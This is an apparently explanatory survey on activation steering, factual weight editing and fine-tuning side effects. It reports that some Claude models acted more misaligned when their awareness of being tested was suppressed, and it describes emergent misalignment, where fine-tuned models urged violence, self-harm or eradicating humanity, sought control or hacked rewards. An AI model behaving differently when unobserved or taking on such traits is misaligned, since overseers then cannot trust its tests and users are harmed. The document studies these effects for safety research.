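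Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the strength where the steered text was as coherent as prompted text. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting scored 95.7.

| Strength | Steering at one layer | Steering at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every token | 50.1 | 91.3 |
| Varies by token | 74.7 | 96.4 |

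All four methods in the table learned their directions by imitating the prompt. A mean-difference vector at one layer scored only 30.2. Varying the strength helped a great deal at one layer, but much less when the researchers steered at every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, constant steering at every layer did slightly better than varying the strength. Later layers may explain this, since Heyman and Vandeputte found that they partly corrected constant steering and brought the activations closer to those of the prompted model.

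Steering at every layer with varying strength beat the prompt in all three models, a better result than Yang and colleagues got with other steering methods. It was less successful with instructions about format. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt achieved 85.7% compliance and the best steering method 71.9%. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a single direction for "sections" cannot specify how many. Adding token-dependent steering at one layer to the prompt raised compliance to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

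The method needs a prompt that already produces the behaviour, so a developer could use that prompt instead. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that users can override prompts with their own instructions. The paper's three benchmarks do not test whether steering resists such attempts.

### Steering in tests before release

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to investigate how the model might behave if it did not detect that it was being tested. The researchers steered along sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and along directions derived by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model mentioned being tested less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose.

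Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools used to assess the model. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had little effect on other evaluation results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern in that model. Even with steering, Mythos Preview showed misaligned behaviour less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

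The rise in cooperation with misuse could mean that these models behave worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic suggests that, for Opus 4.6, suspecting a test may instead be part of how the model recognises misuse in general. Steering would then have weakened a safeguard that also operates in real use, and the test would overstate the risk. The small changes on other evaluations are also hard to interpret because, as Mowshowitz reads the system card, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested.

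## Can a single fact be rewritten in the weights?

Steering works only while the software adds the vector, so a developer who wants a model to name Claudia Sheinbaum as president of Mexico would usually prefer to edit the weights permanently. On direct questions, an edit can make the model rank the new answer above the old one almost every time. It is much harder to make the model's other answers consistent with the new fact, keep unrelated answers unchanged, and repeat the process thousands of times.

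### Treating a weight matrix as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes one matrix, $W$, which maps the activations of the neurons in one MLP block to the block's output. When the model processes the last token of a subject such as "Mexico", these activations form a vector $k$, and the block adds $Wk$ to the residual stream. ROME treats $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ as a value that holds the information retrieved about it. The key is the whole vector of activations, whereas the neuron-by-neuron picture of an MLP block gives each neuron its own key.

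Suppose the matrix stores many facts, with their keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. ROME assumes that training has made the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible, which implies that $(WK - V)K^{\top} = 0$. To insert a new fact with key $k^*$ and value $v^*$, we need a matrix $W' = W + \Delta$ that satisfies

$$W'k^* = v^*$$

and adds as little error as possible. Because of the condition on $W$, the added error is exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the sum of the squared changes to the stored values. So we minimise $\|\Delta K\|^2$ while requiring $\Delta k^* = r$, where $r = v^* - Wk^*$ is the change the new fact needs. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives

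$$\Delta C = \Lambda k^{*\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

for some unknown vector $\Lambda$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and using the constraint to find $\Lambda$ gives the edit:

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The update is rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any key, it changes the output only along $r$, by an amount that depends on the key.

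For a small example, take a block with two neurons and two outputs, and let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. We want the key $k^* = (1, 0)$ to return $v^* = (0, 1)$. It currently returns $(1, 0)$, so $r = (-1, 1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

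The new fact is in place, and the key $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to $k^*$, still returns $(0, 1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0, 1.4)$. Its overlap with $k^*$ is 0.6, so it receives 60% of the change meant for $k^*$. If $k^*$ stands for Mexico and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Guatemala, the edit has changed what the model returns for both countries.

The matrix $C$, the key covariance, limits this damage by measuring how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Suppose the new key is $(1, 1)$ and the stored keys use the second neuron much more than the first, so that $C$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit then depends mostly on the first neuron. The key $(1, 0)$ receives 90% of the change and $(0, 1)$ only 10%. An edit that ignored $C$ would give each half. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues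 estimate $C$ from activations on Wikipedia text.

They compute $k^*$ by placing each of 50 short random texts before the subject and averaging the activations at the subject's last token. To find $v^*$, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer. A second term in the objective discourages changes to how the model continues "Mexico is a", so that it still treats Mexico as a country.

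In single edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one on virtually every edited CounterFact prompt and on 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the true answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also succeeded on the edited prompts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine and still described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before.

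### Many edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. It gives up the exact constraint and balances new facts against old ones. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the changes they need, the update to a layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

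where $C_0$ is the average covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count. In the two-neuron example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the new key would return $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway to its target. The overlapping key would return $(0.3, 1.1)$, so it too would change by half as much as under ROME.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). For each fact, the researchers find a residual stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. They update layer 3 to supply a sixth of the necessary change, run the model again, update layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continue until layer 8 supplies all of the remainder. If every update worked perfectly, each layer would contribute an equal share.

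After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on similar subjects, compared with the unedited model's 83.5% on similar subjects. ROME, which had to insert the facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three. The scores only measure which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop edits from disturbing stored facts at all. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of $K_0$, then look for directions at right angles to all of them, which together make up the null space. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, then $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$ projects onto it, and any update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the stored values alone:

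$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

AlphaEdit chooses the $\Delta$ that best inserts the new facts, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits.

Suppose the key to protect in the small example is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The only free direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Leaving out the penalties, the edit becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $(1, 0)$ returns $(0, 1)$ as intended, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns itself. But $(0, 1)$, whose output the ROME edit did not change, now returns $(0.75, 0.25)$, because it was not on the list of keys to protect. Adding it to the list would have left no free direction and made the edit impossible.

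Real models also have few free directions. Fang and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which measure how much the stored keys use each direction, are rarely exactly zero. They therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. The equation above then holds only approximately, and only for facts that the Wikipedia sample represents.

All three methods assume that the model recalls a fact in its MLP blocks as it processes the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues conjectured when they introduced ROME that any single middle layer could store any fact, while MEMIT assumes that a range of layers contributes. AlphaEdit edits the same site as whichever method it modifies and also assumes that there are enough free directions. The choice of site came from causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to the best layer to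 edit. The original traces also contained exceptions to the last-token pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact tests specificity with questions about similar subjects. *Precise Localization of Memories*, a paper submitted to a 2025 conference, mostly uses different questions about the same subject. In its example, an edit changes a model's answer about the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles. The edited model also answers Los Angeles when asked for the previous host city.

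Editing one fact about a subject with ROME is likely to affect other facts about it, because of how ROME computes its key. ROME averages activations over random text followed by the subject, so the key for an edit to Mexico's president identifies Mexico but contains nothing about presidents. "Mexico's capital is" and "Mexico's president is" both begin with "Mexico", so the model computes the same key at that word. The edited matrix therefore adds the signal for Sheinbaum in both cases, and later layers have to filter it out when the question is about the capital.

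The same paper also tests for ripple effects, the further changes that an edit implies. For example, the edited model should answer "no" when asked whether the old president is still in office. The table shows the paper's results for GPT-J, as percentages. The last column measures how often the model keeps its old answers, mostly to other questions about the edited subject.

| Method | Edited fact | Implications (three tests) | Other facts (two tests) |
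|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5 | 21.7, 14.8, 18.6 | – |
| ROME | 99.2 | 74.1, 16.1, 29.2 | 37.4, 33.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5, 16.7, 25.9 | 53.2, 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 100.0 | 75.2, 22.2, 40.3 | 25.7, 51.4 |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 100.0 | 98.0, 59.0, 61.5 | 60.6, 52.3 |
| The paper's own method, FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6, 17.5, 37.4 | 84.2, 54.2 |

On the hardest test of implications, ROME and MEMIT hardly improved on the unedited model. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked far better, which suggests that GPT-J could draw many of these inferences from a stated fact. The edits probably did poorly because each one trains a vector to make the model output a particular name, and that vector need not work as the starting point for a further step of reasoning.

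An edit can fail when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate ROME edits. This is because "Space Needle" and "Seattle" produce different keys, and the method's constraint covers only one of them.

FiNE is designed to change one fact without altering others. It scores neurons at the end of the whole question, where the model has already processed the relation, and changes the output weights of the few that most promote the old answer. It preserved other facts much better than ROME did, but it was hardly any better on the hardest implications of an edit, and the edited model's text was more repetitive. FiNE's designers ran this comparison themselves, so the results need an independent test.

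### What happens after thousands of edits

Each edit slightly changes the values of overlapping keys, and these changes add up. ROME began to degrade after about 32 successive edits in the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow decline followed by a sudden collapse. In its experiment using MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, the model did steadily worse on neighbouring facts, but it forgot little more than a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

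The AlphaEdit paper reports a test of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 65.7% of the edited prompts with MEMIT and 98.9% with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, so its projection did not protect all the facts that the test checked.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same probability scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the score on edited prompts was between 48% and 49.3% in all four models they tested, about what guessing would achieve. At 10,000, it was still about 48% in two models but had risen to 69.4% in Llama 3 8B and 97.8% in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may use up the available null space. This would explain the fall but not the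 recovery, since further edits should not free any space. They leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the test.

The edits also reduced general ability. Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. The original AlphaEdit experiments stopped at 3,000 edits, before most of this damage appeared.

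How well editing works also depends on the model's design. AlphaEdit scored 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B after 2,000 edits but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan think this rescaling may break the calculation of the new value. AlphaEdit also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but even before editing, Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability when only one was correct, so the test may be faulty.

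### How realistic generation lowers the scores

Most of these results depend on probabilities, or on tests that help the model produce the right answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, studied how much this help inflates the scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so no edit could interfere with another.

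The usual test relies on teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct earlier tokens, whatever it predicted for them. If the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have begun with the wrong name can still get credit for "Coppola". A model that gets each token right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are right will average 90% on this test. Without that help, it would write a three-token answer correctly only 73% of the time, because every token has to be right.

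The usual test also gives the model the bare question used for the edit, cuts its output to the length of the right answer, and awards partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues instead added ordinary task instructions, let the model write from its own earlier tokens until it stopped naturally, and had a language model judge the whole answer. The table gives success rates under the usual test and this realistic one. The last column gives the range of realistic test scores across models after 1,000 successive edits.

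| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 → 61.1 | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 56.0 | 22.9–53.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 → 33.3 | 90.3 → 54.4 | – | 0 |
| ROME | 95.5 → 58.5 | 84.5 → 55.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 → 55.2 | 85.0 → 56.3 | 96.7 → 64.9 | 0–0.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 | 1.5–2.2 |
| WISE | 99.8 → 21.6 | 97.9 → 2.4 | 91.0 → 12.1 | 6.0–19.5 |

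MEND trains a separate network to compute each weight update, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules. The average score over all methods and models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. Scores also fell sharply on CounterFact and on ZsRE, another common benchmark, when Yang and colleagues switched to the realistic test, so the new dataset was not the main cause of the drop.

They then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Each column below includes the changes from the columns before it.

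| Method | Usual test | Instructions added | No teacher forcing | Judged by a model | Natural stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points and WISE's by 24.6. For every method except GRACE, letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score more than removing teacher forcing did. One edited model correctly answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the winner's name. Another correctly wrote "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

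Repeating the right name is a milder failure than adding a false continuation, which would mislead the user. If the model repeats the right name, the edit has partly worked, and a developer could remove the repetition by cutting the answer short. GRACE has a more basic problem, because adding ordinary instructions to the question removed more than half its apparent success.

The collapse after 1,000 edits weakens the case for editing more. ROME's original code computed its keys inconsistently, but that does not explain the collapse, because Yang and colleagues used a corrected version. They made these edits one at a time, which puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because it works best when it inserts all the facts at once. But even with larger batches, neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 edits.

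### Fine-tuning as a baseline

In the early editing papers, fine-tuning looked like a poor alternative to dedicated editing methods. In the MEMIT experiments, GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 edits scored 99.4% on the edited prompts but could no longer write usable text. In the AlphaEdit experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on one batch after another made its text highly repetitive.

Fine-tuning does better in newer comparisons. In the realistic test of single edits, the fine-tuning method FT-M did slightly better than ROME on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b, and worse on Llama-3-8b. It generalised better than ROME to reworded questions in all three models, by as much as 15 percentage points. In the GPT-J comparison above, edits made by fine-tuning with LoRA also carried over to their implications better than ROME's did. The details of the fine-tuning evidently matter a great deal, so beating one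 weak version of it is little evidence that a new editing method is good.

FT-M was also the only one of the six methods to keep a substantial share of its edits after 1,000 of them, 40.5% on average. But after FT-M's edits, Llama-2-7b-chat kept only 7.2% of its answers to unrelated questions, Mistral-7b 20.4% and Llama-3-8b 0.4%. Models edited with GRACE kept all their unrelated answers but learned almost none of the new ones.

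People who work on editing can fairly object to parts of this criticism. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and said they did not intend it for large-scale use. Yang and colleagues describe their results as proof that the problems exist, not as a survey of every method, and still consider efficient editing worth pursuing. Their six methods do not include AlphaEdit, which was designed for long sequences of edits.

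Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction gives some idea of how AlphaEdit might perform. Their probability scores matched the published ones, but the models wrote incoherent text. They suspected the text-generation function, which seemed to mishandle prompts of different lengths. Replacing it improved the unedited models' output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. They could not tell whether the published code or the edits themselves caused the remaining problem.

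## Why does fine-tuning change more than it was asked to?

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can overwrite its answers to unrelated questions, and training it to behave differently on one task can also change its behaviour on others. In 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also recommended violence when asked about something else. Training examples specify what a model should write for only some prompts, so its responses to other prompts depend on how training happens to fit the examples.

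### The loss and the penalty

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, $\theta$, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The task loss is usually the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the example responses, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the old model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

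Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the next token $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the old one. The constant $\lambda$ is the weight on this divergence.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the old model gives the wanted one a probability of 0.1. Without a penalty, training pushes that probability towards 1. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9996 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and at 0.48 when $\lambda$ is 1. If the old model had instead given the wanted token a probability of one in a million, even a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would hold it at about 0.69. A penalty that hardly affects a familiar task can therefore stop a model learning an unfamiliar one.

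The penalty also applies only to the prompts on which the developer computes it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) computes it on the training examples, so the objective does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on any other input.

### Why a small adapter can have broad effects

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin trained matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

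$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. (Most software also multiplies $BA$ by a constant.)

It would be easy to conclude that such a small change must have a narrow effect. But the rank limits how many directions the adapter can write along, not how many inputs it affects. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$, $A$ is a single row $a^{\top}$, and the new output is

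$$W'x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

If $a \cdot x$ is 2 on a programming question and 1.8 on a question about what to do when bored, the rank-one adapter shifts the activations for both along $b$ by nearly the same amount, much as a steering vector would. A ROME edit is also rank one, but ROME chooses $a$ to limit the effect on other facts, and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

Rank-one adapters do have broad effects in practice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how one such adapter, trained on narrow bad advice, was enough to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

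### Many changes fit the same examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand conversations in which the user makes a false claim and the model politely disagrees. A model that disagrees only with false claims and a model that always disagrees would both fit these examples perfectly. The task loss is the same for both, so minimising it does not determine which one the developer gets, a problem researchers call underspecification.

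A linear model with two inputs gives some idea of what settles the matter instead. Let its output be the strength of some new behaviour:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The input $x_1$ is 1 when the request is about code and 0 otherwise. The input $x_2$ is 2 whenever a user has asked for help with anything, so the network represents this broad property more strongly. Every training example is a coding request, with inputs $(1, 2)$ and a target of 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ would fit the data exactly and confine the behaviour to code. But if both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent moves them in proportion to the inputs, and they end at $(0.2, 0.4)$. These weights also fit the data exactly, and the change has a length of only 0.45 instead of 1. On a request unrelated to code, the inputs are $(0, 2)$ and the output is 0.8.

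A real model behaved similarly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also used Spanish and capitals on ordinary chat prompts, even though a rule to use them only for mathematics would have fitted every training example.

### Emergent misalignment

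The best-known case of this spillover comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on Python tasks in which a user makes an innocent request and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They had removed comments and variable names that might give the flaw away. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some answers the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

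A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether the answer was harmless and well meant) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in the smaller Qwen models.

Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with the insecure code and with three newer datasets of subtly harmful advice. They trained on 5,400 examples from each dataset and then asked eight general questions in three formats each, for a total of 24. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training. The last column is for models trained on good answers about the same subjects.

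| Training data | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, questions from the training field | Misaligned, general questions, after good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 19.0 | 51.6 | 1.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 11.2 | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 19.4 | 16.8 | 0.1 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between bad and good answers on the three advice datasets is too large to be an accident. The models trained on legal and security advice gave misaligned answers more often on general questions than in the field they were trained on, partly because many of their answers in that field were incoherent and so could not count.

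Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak because the misaligned model may still refuse a plainly harmful request. It can result from training data that looks harmless. Tan and colleagues produced it with data that expressed only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Why the broad change comes more easily

One explanation is that the broad change is smaller than the narrow one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs a smaller change to its weights to become misaligned in general than in one field only, and that the general solution is also more stable. A KL penalty could keep the misalignment narrow, but a little further training without the penalty made it broad. The linear model above behaves the same way, since the weights $(0.2, 0.4)$ are closer to the starting point than $(1, 0)$.

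In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better aligned elsewhere. Such a solution may still exist, but the result suggests that the broad one does not depend on a particular schedule. They could also partly predict a fine-tuned model's score on a question from the activations that question produced before fine-tuning, so some of the pattern is already present in the original model.

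Several groups think this existing structure is a persona. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, and someone who hides security flaws in other people's code is probably malicious. On this view, fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate, instead of teaching it a new rule about code. In support of this, researchers at OpenAI found a small number of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-4o that could cause or suppress the effect.

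The intent implied by the examples also matters. When the user in the training data asks for insecure code for educational purposes, the broad effect largely goes away, even though the code is just as insecure. Erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which others blame, cannot be the main cause, because training on good legal, medical and security advice had almost no effect. Erosion would still explain why even training on good code raised the rate from 0.08% to 1.3%.

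These accounts could all be partly true. A ready-made persona would be a strongly represented broad property, like $x_2$ in the linear model, so gradient descent would use it. But Domingues and colleagues point out that each account is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and found that a difference in answer length largely explained how quickly they could reverse it. Training on forty examples of safe advice, with answers much longer than the risky ones, seemed to realign the model, which stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could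 misalign a realigned model a second time. Sudden turns in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, also did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

The usual measurement has problems too. Most studies use fewer than about fifty questions, and the measured rate changes when researchers change the judge, the thresholds or the answer format. Researchers can also mistake lost ability for bad intent. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They leave out any item from the field of the training data and compare each model with itself before fine-tuning. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

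The control models showed almost no misalignment, so the effect comes from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different rates of the eight individual behaviours. This fits an earlier observation that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations. A developer who sees a low overall rate could easily miss a large rise in one behaviour. The effect seems real, but a rate from a single set of eight questions is weak evidence about its size, and even weaker evidence about whether a remedy has worked.

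### Ways to narrow the change

Kaczér and colleagues compared several remedies that developers can apply during training. They treated the narrow bad behaviour as the task, so a good remedy should preserve it while preventing misalignment elsewhere. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Incoherent, general questions (%) | Narrow behaviour learned (%) |
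|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Random ordinary data, 5% extra | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected ordinary data, 5% extra | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Steering during training | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |

The KL penalty removed most of the broad misalignment, but also nearly half of the narrow behaviour. In the linear model, a penalty on the output for the training prompt shrinks both weights in the same proportion, so it weakens the behaviour everywhere without making it narrower. In the real results, the penalty reduced the broad misalignment proportionally more than the narrow behaviour, but it still weakened both.

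The penalty did the most harm on unfamiliar tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra exercise in which the arithmetic signs swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped signs, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, so it is unclear how often the problem would arise in practice. Penalising changes in the activations instead of the output probabilities barely changed emergent misalignment.

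Adding ordinary data attacks underspecification directly. If the linear model also sees the input $(0, 2)$ with a target of 0, the only weights that fit both examples are $(1, 0)$, which confine the behaviour to code. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers. They got the best results by choosing examples that an aligned model finds much easier to predict than a misaligned one does. If $\ell_{\text{good}}$ is the aligned model's loss on an answer and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ is the average loss of several misaligned models, the score is

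$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{bad}} - \ell_{\text{good}}}{\ell_{\text{good}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops answers with unusually low losses from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores about 0.1 and is less useful. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so they filtered those out. The misaligned models came from the other three datasets, so the method does not require a developer to know the problem in the new data beforehand. It does require training some misaligned models and running them once over the candidate examples.

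Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training. Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it afterwards. In GPT-4.1 this almost eliminated emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. They propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole.

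They supported this with two checks. First, a similar instruction that did not mention flawed code had no such effect. Second, "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation against capitals only after they taught the model that "Alice" always writes in capitals.

Inoculation worked much less well in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model than in GPT-4.1, though it did better in a 32-billion-parameter one. It also requires the developer to name the trait in advance. More worryingly, the trait may still be there afterwards. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that mentions only insecure code, such as "You write insecure code", could bring back broad misalignment in an inoculated model. Domingues and colleagues cite further cases in which models passed the standard questions after a remedy but misbehaved when the context resembled the training data. Inoculated models therefore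 need testing with a range of system prompts.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) applies the same idea to the activations. The developer computes a direction for the unwanted trait, adds it at one layer throughout training, and removes it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the direction during training means the model no longer needs to move that way itself to fit the data.

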